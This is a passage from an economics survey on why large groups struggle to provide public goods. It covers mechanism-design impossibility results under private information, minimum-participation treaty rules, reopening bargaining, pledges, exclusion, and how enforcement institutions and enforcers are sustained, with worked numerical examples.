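- The ten members must expect to do worse by reopening the negotiations.
- If one of the ten drops out while the agreement is forming, the other nine must want to reopen it in the next period, so that she cannot free ride for long.

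A ten-member agreement can last if each round of negotiations has between about a 1.3 and a 5 per cent chance of producing one. If the chance is higher, members are too tempted to negotiate again in the hope of becoming outsiders. If it is lower, one member could safely leave, because the other nine would settle for what they have rather than negotiate again. Karp and Sakamoto call the right level of confidence "sober optimism". Even with it, the group needs at least 20 rounds on average to reach the agreement, and the model does not explain how people would come to share this confidence.

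## What if people can hide how much the public good is worth to them?

In the treaty models, countries free ride by letting an agreement go ahead without them. A group can rule this out by requiring unanimity, so that a single refusal stops the project. But the group still has to decide who pays what, and members have a reason to understate what the project is worth to them if no one else knows.

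Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that private values are enough to stop large groups from carrying out efficient projects. In their model, everyone must agree to a project, each person's value for it is private and independent of the others' values, and payments have to cover the cost. Under very mild conditions, the probability that an efficient project goes ahead tends to zero as n grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project is worth doing.

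Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, had reached a similar result for a firm that wants to build a polluting plant. The firm has to compensate the residents. Each resident can veto the plant, and only she knows how much the pollution would hurt her. The difficulty is the same, except that residents exaggerate a harm instead of understating a benefit.

### A proof in an example

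Suppose a project costs 1 per head, and each person values it at either 0 or 3, with equal chance. The average value is 1.5, so in a group of 100 the project is worth its cost 99.96 per cent of the time.

Charging everyone 1 would fail, because anybody who values the project at 0 would refuse. Charging only those who admit to valuing it at 3 gives them a reason to report 0. Other bargaining procedures might do better, but each has an equivalent scheme in which people report their values, the reports determine the decision and the payments, and honest reporting is an equilibrium. Any limit on what these schemes can achieve therefore applies to all bargaining procedures.

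Call the difference that a person's report makes to the probability of provision her influence. If the project goes ahead with probability 0.50 when she reports 3 and 0.42 when she reports 0, her influence is 0.08. The proof then takes five steps:

1. Someone who values the project at 0 pays nothing on average, since otherwise she would refuse.
2. Someone who values it at 3 could report 0 and also pay nothing. She would lose only 3 times her influence, so that is the most the scheme can charge her on average.
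3. Half the people value the project at 3, so the average payment per person is at most 1.5 times the average influence.
4. The expected cost per head equals the probability of provision, because the project costs 1 per head when it goes ahead. If payments cover the cost on average, the probability of provision is at most 1.5 times the average influence.
5. The average influence is at most about 0.8/√n, so the probability of provision is at most about 1.2/√n.

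The last step holds because people's total influence is limited. Each case in which the project goes ahead adds to the influence of everyone who reported 3 and subtracts from the influence of everyone who reported 0, so total influence is greatest if the project goes ahead exactly when the 3s outnumber the 0s. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, show more generally that simple majority rule maximises influence. Under majority rule, a person's report changes the outcome only if the others are evenly split. With 100 others, the chance of that is about 8 per cent, the same as the chance of getting exactly 50 heads in 100 coin tosses.

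The bound is 0.12 for 100 people and 0.012 for 10,000. The true maximum is much lower in large groups:

| n | Chance that the project is worth its cost | Bound on the chance of provision | Highest chance under any scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 38% | 36% |
| 100 | 99.96% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 1.2% | practically zero |

Majority rule gives people as much influence as possible, but it doesn't raise enough money. In a group of 100, it would raise about 12 units on average, while the project would cost 100 and go ahead about half the time, for an average cost of about 50. The best scheme has to approve the project far less often. Payments can cover the cost only if, averaged over the cases in which the project goes ahead, at least two-thirds of the group value it at 3. With 100 people, that is about as unlikely as getting 66 heads in 100 coin tosses.

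The general proof uses the same reasoning. Neeman (2004) explains in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* that a single decision cannot depend closely on each of many independent reports, so most people can pretend to value the project at zero without noticeably changing the outcome. Mailath and Postlewaite's argument gives a bound that shrinks like 1/n^(1/4), and Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky improved this to 1/√n.

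The outcome is just as discouraging when the scheme isn't tailored to known odds. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) studies a profit-seeking firm that doesn't know the odds and guards against the worst cases first. Under the firm's best scheme, with the values and cost above, the project goes ahead less than 2 per cent of the time even if 90 people out of 100 value it at 3.

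### How fast the cost grows

The cost of the example project rises in proportion to n, as with Oliver and Marwell's computer terminals. This matters because the most a group can collect, if people may refuse to pay, grows only like √n, as Xi and Xie (2021) show in *Strength in Numbers*. In the example, 100 people can contribute at most about 12 units and 10,000 people about 120, although the larger group values the project at about 15,000.

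If the cost grows faster than √n, the probability that the good is provided tends to zero. If it grows sufficiently more slowly than √n, suitable schemes come close to full efficiency. Martin Hellwig had already shown in 2003 that large groups can do well when the total cost is fixed, as with the software licence. Each person then has little influence on the decision, but the group needs only a small payment from her. If the project costs 10 units in total, however many people share it, the best scheme provides it about 81 per cent of the time in a group of 100 and about 99 per cent of the time in a group of 10,000.

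So the theorem covers projects whose cost (or damage, in Rob's case) grows as fast as the number of people affected, but not fixed-cost goods such as Oliver and Marwell's tax loophole.

### What changes if nobody can refuse

The proof depends mainly on the right to refuse. Without it, someone who values the project at 0 can be made to pay, so people can no longer avoid paying by reporting 0.

In the example, a group of 100 could charge each person 1 and build the project without asking anyone what it is worth to them. This would be the right decision 99.96 per cent of the time. When the value of a project is less predictable, the group needs honest reports, and economists have known since the 1970s how to get them.

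In a Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays for the effect of her report on everyone else. Suppose five people would split a cost of 5 equally, and two of them value the project at 3 each while the others value it at 0. The total value is 6, so the project goes ahead, but it would not if one of the two reported 0. The other four value it at 3 between them and pay 4 towards it, so her report costs them 1, and she pays that 1 on top of her own share. She comes out ahead by 1. Under this rule, no one can do better than to report her true value, whatever the others report.

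The group cannot simply hand the extra payments back, because people would then have a reason to influence how large those payments are. The mechanism therefore collects more than the project costs. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) proves that this surplus tends to zero in large groups, where a single report rarely changes the decision. With 101 people in the example, no one pays extra unless exactly 34 of them value the project at 3, which happens about once in 2,900 cases.

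A mechanism that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published in 1979 avoids the surplus. It charges or pays each person according to the average effect that a report like hers would have on the others, given how values are distributed. This amount depends only on her own report, so transferring it to or from the other members doesn't change their incentives. The decision is efficient and the budget balances. But honesty is now best only if the others are honest too, and the designer has to know the distribution of values.

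Hellwig extends this mechanism to groups whose values depend on a common shock, such as news about how dangerous a river is, so that even a large group cannot assume it knows the average value. He also shows that in a group of more than two, no scheme that treats everyone alike can be efficient, balance the budget exactly and keep people honest whatever the distribution of values.

These mechanisms require someone to make people pay, and some of those people lose. In the example, about half the group pay 1 for something worth nothing to them. But everyone would have agreed to the arrangement before learning their own value, because each person could expect to gain 0.5. A right to refuse causes problems only if people can use it after they learn their values. This suggests that a group should decide how to pay for future projects before anyone knows which ones they will like, though people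 who join later may already know.

The group could also let members keep their vetoes and find an outsider to cover the deficit. But if 100 people in the example did this and made the efficient decision, they would pay only about 0.05 of the 100 units themselves, and the outsider would have to pay the rest.

Privacy also matters, because an organiser who knew who valued the project at 3 could ask each of them for about 2 and cancel the project if anyone refused, which would make each of them pivotal. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1997) shows that even this scheme can fail. If a few acceptances get lost in the post, and the expected number lost keeps rising with the size of the group, one missing reply no longer decides whether the project goes ahead.

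### When one person's value gives information about another's

So far we have treated people's values as independent, but they are often correlated, since people read the same news and live beside the same river. Someone who values a flood wall highly may then expect her neighbours to value it more than someone who values it less would expect, and a scheme can exploit this difference in beliefs.

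In an example of Neeman's, two people each value a good at 0 or 1, and each thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other's value matches hers. Suppose that anyone who reports 0 must also take a bet in which she wins 10 if the other person reports 0 and loses 20 if the other reports 1. If the other person reports truthfully, someone whose value is 0 breaks even on average, while someone whose value is 1 loses 10 on average by lying. The designer can make this loss as large as she likes by raising the stakes. She can then charge each person her whole expected gain without giving her a reason to lie, so she can provide the good whenever it is efficient. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea for auctions in the 1980s.

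The bets become enormous when values are only weakly correlated, which makes them poorly suited to householders seeking compensation for pollution. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, therefore allows payments to residents but not from them. He finds that a large group can still reach full efficiency if the budget only has to balance on average.

Suppose a plant would earn 60 units in a town of 100 people. Each resident would suffer either no harm or 1 unit of harm, and the share who would suffer is equally likely to be anything from none to all. The plant should run if at most 60 residents would be harmed. The firm promises to pay each resident about 18.3 units if all 100 report harm, and nothing otherwise.

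A resident who would be harmed thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that everybody else would be too, so the promise is worth about 0.36 to her. That equals her expected loss, since she thinks the plant has a 36 per cent chance of running. A resident who would not be harmed thinks there is only a 0.02 per cent chance that everybody else would be, so she would gain less than 0.004 by lying. The firm can pay her that much to tell the truth, and the cost of keeping people honest disappears as the town grows.

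On average the firm earns 36 units and pays out about 18. But if everyone reports harm, it owes 1,830 units for a plant it will not run. If the budget has to balance in every case, Pesendorfer shows only that large groups have a positive chance of going ahead when there are two levels of harm.

The correlation between people's values is what rescues the project, since the proof for independent values also required balancing only on average. Neeman objects that these schemes assume a person's beliefs about others reveal her own value. Someone may expect all her neighbours to love a new park but have no interest in it herself, and no bet on the neighbours' reports can separate her from a park lover who expects the same thing. Likewise, an unharmed resident who is convinced that the pollution harms everyone else would find Pesendorfer's compensation as attractive as a harmed one does.

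Neeman proves that the probability of provision then tends to zero again, even if values are highly correlated. The proof assumes that every belief gives each possible value at least some minimum probability, and that the cost grows at least in proportion to n. His bound shrinks very slowly, like 1/n^(1/12), so it is weak at ordinary group sizes.

Researchers disagree, partly on technical grounds, about how often beliefs reveal values. Hellwig cites work showing that models in which the Crémer–McLean bets succeed are, in one mathematical sense, typical. Neeman cites a proof that any such model has others arbitrarily close to it in which beliefs don't reveal values. For a real group, the more serious obstacle is probably that the designer would have to know exactly what each kind of person believes about everyone else. Hellwig notes that these bets tend to fail when that information is even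 slightly wrong.

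## Which rules for joining can bring everyone in?

People may stay out of an agreement to provide a public good because they expect it to go ahead without them, even when everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. A group can respond by making the agreement depend more on each signature, or by taking away what outsiders gain.

### A minimum number of members

Almost all international environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). Kolstad explains in *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences* (2011) that without such a rule, only the smallest profitable coalition collapses when one member leaves. A minimum-membership rule raises the size at which one departure causes a collapse.

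In the earlier group of 12, with a total return of 2.4, an endowment of 10 and a fee of 1, six members are enough for those who join to come out ahead. The next table shows the symmetric equilibrium when the agreement binds nobody until more than six have signed.

| Minimum membership | Probability of joining | Chance of an agreement | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.04% | 10.0 |
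| 9 | 0.63 | 29% | 13.0 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 52% | 15.9 |
| 11 | 0.93 | 80% | 20.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 100% | 23.0 |

If all 12 must sign for the agreement to take effect, nobody can lose by signing. A signature has no effect if someone else refuses, and it gains the signer 13 if everyone else signs. The same reasoning works in a group of any size.

But a larger group is more likely to contain someone who doesn't sign, perhaps because she gets nothing from the good or because her letter goes astray. If this happens to one person in 100, a group of 100 will miss at least one signature 63 per cent of the time. The group could allow for a few absentees, but then people will try to be among them. With the total return still at 2.4, a group of 100 that requires 99 signatures reaches an agreement 79 per cent of the time, and one that requires 95 does so 21 per cent of the time.

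The threat to do nothing is also no more credible than before, since 11 signatories could write a new agreement without the last person. The rule therefore works only if the group cannot easily rewrite it, perhaps because national parliaments would have to ratify the new version.

People who want to free ride may still vote for a strict rule. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (2015) models countries that choose the minimum before they decide whether to join. It finds that they will vote for the efficient coalition size and that this coalition will then form. In the group of 12, suppose chance decides who stays out. With a minimum of six, each person gets 16.5 on average, and each additional required member raises this by about 1.1, so everyone prefers a minimum of 12.

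This agreement about the rule can break down when countries differ. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* points out that a country with enough bargaining power may be able to free ride by negotiating a minimum participation level that can be met without it.

### Waiting for the absentees

Without a written rule, the people who turn up to a meeting could adjourn until everyone else comes. In the earlier example, a good costs 25 and is worth 10 to each person. If three members of a group of four attend, they can buy it at once and gain 1.67 each. If they wait for the fourth, each gains 3.75. When meeting again is little trouble, they will wait, so the fourth person gains nothing by staying away.

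But the small transaction costs that worried Dixit and Olson matter here too, because adding one more person to share the bill saves each of the others only 25/(n(n − 1)), which is 0.0025 in a group of 100. If each meeting costs everyone who attends 0.05, waiting for a single absentee is worthwhile only in groups of up to 22 people. In a larger group, the others will buy the good without her. Each member can work this out, so not everyone will attend.

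Costly participation can also distort a meeting's decision. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) finds that few people attend in equilibrium, and that the attendees hold extreme positions.

### Talks that reopen

Okada's 1993 game gives people a single chance to join. Almost thirty years later, Okada (2022), in *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities*, let them try again. Each round of his later game has three steps:

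1. Everyone who has not yet joined decides whether to join.
2. A randomly chosen member proposes a contract, which can include payments between members. It replaces the existing contract only if every member accepts it.
3. The talks end with probability ε, and people then act under the contract in force. Otherwise, another round begins.

People who join cannot leave. Okada considers equilibria in which people's choices depend only on who has joined and the terms of the current contract, and he excludes the one in which nobody ever joins.

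He proves that if ε is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everybody joins in the first round. If all are equally likely to make proposals, identical people share the gains equally.

The group of 12, this time without a fee, shows why nobody stays out. If 11 people go ahead without the last one, they earn 22 each and she earns 32. Bringing her in afterwards would add 14 to the group's total, and splitting that gain equally would give her 33.2 and the others 23.2 each. But if the 11 refuse to sign anything without her, all 12 can negotiate as equals in the next round and get 24 each. The 11 therefore prefer to refuse, as long as the talks are unlikely to end before then and leave everyone with 10. Since staying out would only delay the agreement, she does better to join at once.

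Applied to the linear game, Okada's argument requires

ε < 1/((r − 1)(n − 1))

This means that the talks must be able to last for more than (r − 1)(n − 1) rounds on average:

| n | Rounds needed with r = 2.4 | Rounds needed with m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 15 | 68 |
| 100 | 139 | 5,841 |

Larger groups need longer talks because each member gains less by refusing to go ahead without the absentee. Refusing recovers the 10 units that the absentee would have kept, but the whole group shares them, so each person gets only 10/n. By refusing, each member also risks losing most of the benefits of cooperation. With a fixed private return, those benefits grow with the group, which makes refusing even riskier.

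Okada's other main result is that, for any ε, everyone joins within n rounds in every equilibrium in which people don't randomise, unless the talks end first. This requires that a coalition and a newcomer can always earn more together than apart, which is true in the linear game. If nobody new were ever going to join, any outsider could join and take a share of the extra gains, so at least one person must join in each round.

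The probability that everyone joins is therefore at least (1 − ε)^(n−1). If the talks have a 5 per cent chance of ending each round, this minimum is 86 per cent for a group of four, 57 per cent for a group of 12 and 0.6 per cent for a group of 100. Several people may join in the same round, so the true probability can be higher.

These results are consistent with the 1993 result, in which people have one chance to join and the probability of joining falls to zero as the group grows. The later efficiency results instead fix the group's size and let ε approach zero. If the talks always end after one round, typically only a small group joins in the later model too. The 1993 result also concerns people who randomise, whom the theorem about joining within n rounds leaves out.

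The later theorem assumes that people cannot leave. If they can, the same small coalition may form again in every round, although there is still an equilibrium in which everyone joins. The theorem also assumes that the current contract stays in force while members renegotiate it. Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, notes that eventual full membership is no longer assured if each contract lasts for one period and talks then start over.

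Real treaties often fail to meet these conditions. Canada, for example, withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Okada suggests that morals, domestic politics and public opinion may have to keep signatories from leaving.

### Conditional pledges

People can also set their own conditions. Someone in the group of 12 might pledge to contribute if at least 11 others do. An organiser collects the pledges, finds the largest set of people whose conditions are all met, and charges only them. Some crowdfunding sites use a simpler version, in which backers pay only if the project reaches its target.

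If everyone makes the pledge that requires 11 others, each person is pivotal. The group doesn't have to agree on a minimum. The organiser applies the conditions automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to carry out a threat.

However, people may choose weaker conditions. Suppose six of twelve people each pledge to contribute if five others do, and the other six pledge nothing. Nobody gains by changing her pledge, just as nobody gains by leaving or joining a six-member agreement. Conditional pledges therefore make full cooperation possible, but they also allow half the group to free ride.

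Pledges are more useful when a fixed number of contributors is enough. Without them, a very large group clears the fallen tree 64 per cent of the time in the best symmetric equilibrium. If nobody sets out until at least three people have pledged to help, the figure rises to 70 per cent. If an organiser then picks three of the volunteers at random, it rises to 83 per cent, because each volunteer is less likely to have to do the work when many come forward. The tipping point also disappears, as it did in the agreement game.

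Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study groups whose members have private information. They look for the best scheme in which people report honestly and follow the instructions they receive. In large groups, a simple organisation of volunteers does almost as well. As the group grows, the chance of success approaches one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction of contributors falls. Pledges can therefore work very well in a large group if a small enough fraction has to act, but no such scheme can make a large group's project likely to succeed if it needs too many people. Even then, good organisation can substantially improve the odds for groups of ordinary size.

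### Penalties and exclusion

A penalty on outsiders can make joining worthwhile even for someone whose signature isn't needed. In the group of 12 with a fee of 1, a person who joins an agreement that would have gone ahead anyway loses 9, so a penalty above 9 is enough to bring her in. With the same endowment and fee, the necessary penalty is below 11 however large the group is.

For climate agreements, the usual proposal is a trade penalty. Karp and Sakamoto cite William Nordhaus, who concluded in 2015 that countries might need trade sanctions to solve climate change. But the effect of sanctions depends on how many countries impose them. In the group of 12, if each member of the agreement imposes a tariff that costs every outsider 1, an outsider facing six members loses only 6 and still prefers to stay out. Once there are ten members, the remaining two will join. The agreement can therefore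 get stuck at six members even though universal membership would be stable. Sanctions may also cost the members something, which gives each of them a reason to let others impose them.

Members can instead refuse to share the good itself with outsiders. This is possible with a private road or a telephone network, but not with clean air. If members could commit to keeping outsiders out forever, everyone would want to join. But once the good exists, members can make money by selling outsiders access. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, show that this can bring back free riding.

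In their example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20. The best plan is to split the cost of the high-quality cable equally, which leaves each family 8 better off.

If one family refuses to contribute, the other can buy a cable alone and later sell access at a price that splits the benefit of access equally. The buyer then gains 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the better cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the worse one, so it buys the worse one. The family that refused gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by cooperating. The buyer could threaten to deny access, but it would lose the 10 it could charge if it carried out the threat.

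Each family therefore wants the other to buy the cable. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each offers to share the cost with probability 5/7, so they buy the better cable together only 51 per cent of the time.

Ellingsen and Paltseva also analyse larger groups, in which members choose the quality of the good and then sell access to outsiders. The number who join depends on how much of the gain outsiders can keep when they buy access. In a group of 100, everybody joins if outsiders can keep half the gain. If they can keep 60 per cent, 67 join and quality is about 80 per cent of the ideal. If they can keep 75 per cent, only 34 join and quality falls to about half the ideal. As the group grows, the share who join levels off above zero unless outsiders can keep the entire gain. Exclusion can therefore prevent membership from vanishing, but it doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome.

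### A vote that binds everyone

Dixit and Olson outline a kind of coercion that restores efficiency. A binding vote is a familiar way to coerce people with their approval. Suppose a group of 100 votes on whether to buy the good that costs 25 and charge everyone an equal share. If the proposal passed, each person would gain 9.75, and she would have to pay her share even if she had voted against it. She therefore has no reason to oppose it, though she might well stay out of a voluntary agreement.

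A vote can also work when taking part has a small cost that would make voluntary bargaining fail. If attending a voluntary meeting costs 0.05, nobody attends. If voting costs the same amount and there is no quorum, a single vote in favour is enough to pass the proposal. The members then face a volunteer's dilemma with a very low cost, and in the symmetric equilibrium of a very large group the proposal fails only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

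Majorities can make poor decisions when people value the good differently. Suppose a project costs 100, split equally among 100 people. If 51 people value it at 1.2 each and the rest at 0, it passes even though it is worth only about 61 in total, and 49 people have to pay for something they don't want. If 49 people value it at 3 each and the rest at 0, it fails even though it is worth 147.

The more basic objection to compulsion is that it gives up the voluntariness that the Coase theorem was supposed to preserve. Ellingsen and Paltseva question whether Dixit and Olson define voluntariness in the most reasonable way. They accept that people should be free to ignore others' offers, but find it more debatable to assume, as Dixit and Olson do, that someone who stays away also cannot make an early offer of her own.

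Asking everyone to agree in advance to obey majority decisions may not answer the objection, because someone who expects the others to agree can refuse and still enjoy whatever goods they vote to provide. A binding vote therefore works better in a town or company that already has authority over its members than among countries, which can refuse to take part.

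## What does it take to enforce contributions on many people?

A town or company with authority over its members still has to make them pay. In the linear game, someone who withholds a unit keeps 1 and gives up her private return on it, r/n. If the authority catches her with probability q and fines her F for each unit withheld, she does at least as well to contribute if

qF ≥ 1 − r/n

With r at 2.4, the expected penalty needed for each unit withheld is 0.4 in a group of four, 0.8 in a group of 12 and 0.976 in a group of 100. It never exceeds 1, so a one in ten chance of a penalty of 10 per unit withheld is enough at any group size.

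If everyone contributes fully, each person's payoff rises by r − 1 for every unit she starts with. In the example, where each person starts with 10 units, the gain is 14. Enforcement is therefore worthwhile in a group of any size if it costs less than 14 per person.

An authority cannot take more than people have, so it must inspect often enough that the expected penalty outweighs the gain from free riding. In the group of four, a lone free rider gains 4 and ends the round with 28, so even an authority that takes everything must catch at least one free rider in seven. In the group of 100, a lone free rider gains 9.76 and ends with 33.76, so the authority must catch at least 29 per cent. This share barely rises in larger groups, so the number of inspections must grow roughly in proportion to group size. If an inspection costs 5 and always detects free riding, the group pays about 1.5 per head,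 whether it has a hundred members or a million.

### When the cost per head rises

Inspections may become more expensive as a group spreads out. In *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, Dixit (2004) models traders around a circle, where distance can be social or cultural as well as geographic. A monitor at one point on the circle checks every trade, at a cost proportional to the trade's distance from the monitor. Adding traders to the same circle leaves the average cost per check unchanged, but making the circle 100 times longer at the same density makes each check 100 times as expensive on average.

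The traders can slow this rise by dividing the circle into sections, each with its own monitor, and sharing the names of cheats through a central office. With the best number of sections, the cost per trade rises only tenfold when the circle becomes 100 times longer. The cost per trade falls when traders are closer together, because more trades share the cost of the messages.

The diamond industry has a system like this. Its exchanges, about twenty in all, settle their own disputes, and if a trader refuses to pay an award, every exchange displays his name and photograph. Local monitors have better information, but Dixit warns that they may favour a local trader over a foreigner.

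Other costs per head fall as the group grows. According to *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms*, making laws and setting up their enforcement is a fixed cost, while the marginal cost of informal monitoring rises as a community grows. Formal enforcement therefore eventually becomes cheaper than informal monitoring.

### Who pays for the punishment?

Under peer punishment, individuals punish free riders at their own expense. People can instead pay in advance into a fund for punishing free riders, which is called pool punishment. Peer punishment costs nothing when everybody contributes, but a fund has running costs even then, just as a town pays its police in a year without crime.

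Both arrangements create a new opportunity to free ride, known as second-order free riding. Suppose that inspections cost each member of the group of 100 about 1.5 units. Someone who contributes to the public good but not to the inspections saves that amount, while the inspection budget falls by only 1 per cent. If people who do this earn more than those who pay for enforcement, others will copy them until enforcement collapses and ordinary free riding returns.

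Second-order free riders, who contribute but leave punishment to others, are hard to punish under peer punishment. When everyone contributes, there is nobody to punish, so people who would never punish look the same as those who would. If people instead pay into a fund for punishment, its accounts show who has paid. This need not create a third level of free riding, because the same payment covers punishing both those who don't contribute and those who don't pay into the fund.

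*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares the two arrangements in a model in which people copy those who do well. Pool punishment prevails if the fund also punishes second-order free riders. Otherwise, peer punishment prevails. Neither emerges unless people can also stay out of the joint project, according to a summary of this work by IIASA, a research institute in Austria.

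People may not need that option if they interact mainly with their neighbours. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, simulates people on a grid who copy neighbours with higher payoffs. The outcome depends mostly on whether the fine for not paying into the fund exceeds the payment. In one set of simulations, the payment is 1 and second-order free riders pay half the full fine. The people who support the fund die out when the full fine is 1.99, but the second-order free riders die out when it is 2.01.

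The fund can sometimes cover its costs even if half the population contributes nothing. But if any second-order free riders survive, they eventually displace the people who pay for the fund, and it becomes insolvent.

### A fund in a very large group

Okada's enforcement agency could punish only its own members. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, study a fund that can fine everybody. Their model has three kinds of people:

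- Free riders pay nothing and face a fine of β.
- Contributors pay c towards the public good but nothing to the fund, and face a smaller fine of αβ, where α is between 0 and 1.
- Funders pay c and also support the fund.

The fund can operate only if at least a share ζ of the group supports it. If too few do, each funder loses γ and nobody pays a fine. Once there are enough, the total cost stays fixed and all funders split it, so each pays γζ if everyone is a funder.

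People meet in random groups. In a very large group, the share of funders almost exactly matches their share of the whole population, so the fund operates if that share is above ζ and not if it is below. Universal funding is then stable under two conditions:

γζ < αβ

γζ + c < β

The first means that supporting the fund costs less than the fine for not supporting it. The second means that supporting the fund and contributing to the public good together cost less than the fine for free riding.

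In one of their examples, c is 1, γ is 1.5, ζ is 20 per cent, and the two fines are 3 and 0.6. If everyone is a funder, each pays 0.3 to the fund, which is less than the smaller fine. Adding c brings each funder's total to 1.3, which is less than the larger fine, so universal funding is stable.

Universal free riding is also stable for any values in this model. The first person to become a funder would lose 2.5 units, and the fund still could not operate. Fines, however large, deter nobody if there is no institution to collect them.

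The outcome therefore depends on the initial share of funders. If everyone else is a free rider, funders take over once they exceed 20 per cent of the population. If everyone else is a contributor, funders must exceed 50 per cent, because with fewer funders each would pay more than the fine of 0.6. Below 50 per cent, contributors displace the funders until the fund has to close, and free riders then displace the contributors.

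Group size makes little difference to these figures. In groups of ten, the shares needed are 24 and 51 per cent instead of 20 and 50. This depends on the fund's total cost rising in proportion to n. If enforcement costs more per head in larger groups, as it does when Dixit's circle gets longer, universal funding eventually becomes unstable unless the fines rise too.

The two conditions don't include the total return, since all three kinds of people enjoy the public good equally. Fines can therefore sustain a fund that does more harm than good. If each unit contributed returned only 1.2 in this example, each person would gain 0.2 from cooperation, but the fund would cost her 0.3. Everyone would be better off if they all free rode, but nobody could gain by being the first to stop paying.

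### Getting enforcement started

*The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, by Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, shows that letting people stay out of a joint project can help a group escape universal free riding. In their model, an institution has a fixed punishment budget per member and divides the total equally among the free riders. With a budget of 1 per member in a group of 100, a lone free rider loses 100, but if everybody free rides, each loses only 1.

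If contributing costs 10, a budget of just over 0.1 per head is enough to keep everyone contributing once they all do. If everyone is free riding, the budget has to exceed 10 per head to get them to contribute. Between these two amounts, the outcome depends on how many people contribute at the start. With a budget of 1 per head, for example, cooperation takes hold only if at least about 90 per cent of people already contribute.

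Suppose that joining the project carries a small fee and people may decline. When most participants are free riders, the project is worth less than the fee, so people leave. Contributors can then form profitable projects among themselves. Free riders may follow and ruin these projects, but then people leave and the cycle restarts. Eventually there are enough contributors, and few enough free riders, that even a small penalty protects the contributors. Sasaki and colleagues find that any budget above 0.1 per head is then enough in the long run, a hundredth of what the group would need if everyone had to take part.

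Rewards work the opposite way. A small budget can persuade a few people to contribute when nobody else does, because they split all of it. Getting everyone to contribute still takes 10 per person.

Two assumptions limit this result. The first is that people who stay out get none of the good, so the argument suits a joint business better than clean air, which outsiders enjoy anyway. The second is that the institution already exists. Sasaki (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, points out that a central authority removes the second-order problem by assumption.

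A group could instead set up its institution while it is still small. Powers and Lehmann, in *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*, simulate this for the period when people took up farming. People live on separate patches of land. Some keep to themselves, while others give up some of their resources to negotiate shared rules. These rules divide the common good between punishing free riders and projects such as irrigation, which allow the land to support more people.

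Institutions that support cooperation take over if groups are small at first, and they keep working after cooperation has made the groups very large. Under the most successful rules, groups spend just enough on punishment to make free riding unprofitable. These rules spread because groups that use them grow faster and send out more migrants. In a single mixed population, everyone would live under the same rules, so better rules could not spread in this way.

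Chance probably helps small groups too. Suppose 10 per cent of a population are willing to fund an institution that needs the support of 20 per cent of a group. A random group of five has enough supporters 41 per cent of the time, because it needs only one. A group of 50 has enough only about 2 per cent of the time, and a group of 1,000 practically never does.

### Who makes the enforcers act?

Enforcers may also shirk, since punishing people takes effort and can be dangerous. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky ask how to motivate them. They compare community enforcement, in which people respond to a free rider by withdrawing their own cooperation, with specialised enforcement, in which some members do nothing but punish.

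If punishing burdens the enforcer little enough relative to the harm it does to a free rider, the best arrangement is for her to punish the free rider once, after which everyone immediately goes back to cooperating. If she fails to punish, everyone stops cooperating. This threat gives her a reason to punish, because she also benefits from cooperation or lives on taxes that depend on it.

Withdrawing cooperation as a second punishment for a free rider would make the enforcer willing to impose only a smaller punishment. She accepts the loss from punishing only because cooperation will continue afterwards, and withdrawing it would reduce her reward.

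Suppose that in the group of 100 with a total return of 2.4, one member becomes the enforcer and the other 99 contribute. Her share of the public good is 23.76 a round. To deter someone who would gain 9.76 by free riding, she must inflict at least that much harm. If she loses one unit for each unit of harm she inflicts, the threat of losing the public good is enough to make her punish when δ is at least 0.29. Without an enforcer, grim trigger requires a higher δ, at least 0.41.

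If the enforcer loses two units for each unit of harm she inflicts, δ has to be at least 0.45, which is higher than grim trigger requires. For cases like this, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that it is best for the enforcer to punish the offender and for the others to also cooperate less for one round.

They also show that appointing an enforcer allows more cooperation once the group is large enough. In the version of their model where everyone interacts, each contribution gives every other member the same benefit regardless of group size, as with a fixed private return. An enforcer in a larger group therefore has more to lose by failing to punish.

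An enforcer also helps cooperation survive accidents. When 1 per cent of contributions fail by accident, cooperation under grim trigger in a group of 100 lasts less than two rounds on average. With an enforcer who mistakenly leaves 1 per cent of offences unpunished, cooperation breaks down only when a contribution fails and the enforcer also fails to punish it, which happens about once in 100 rounds.

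In a group of 10,000, however, mistakes are so common that such a coincidence is likely within two rounds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest a hierarchy in which senior enforcers punish junior ones who fail to act, and cooperation collapses only if every level fails. If senior enforcers also make mistakes 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, adding one senior level brings the average back to about 100 rounds. Each further level allows the group to be 100 times larger. But mistakes are less likely to be independent if the whole hierarchy is corrupt.

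### Enforcers who abuse their power

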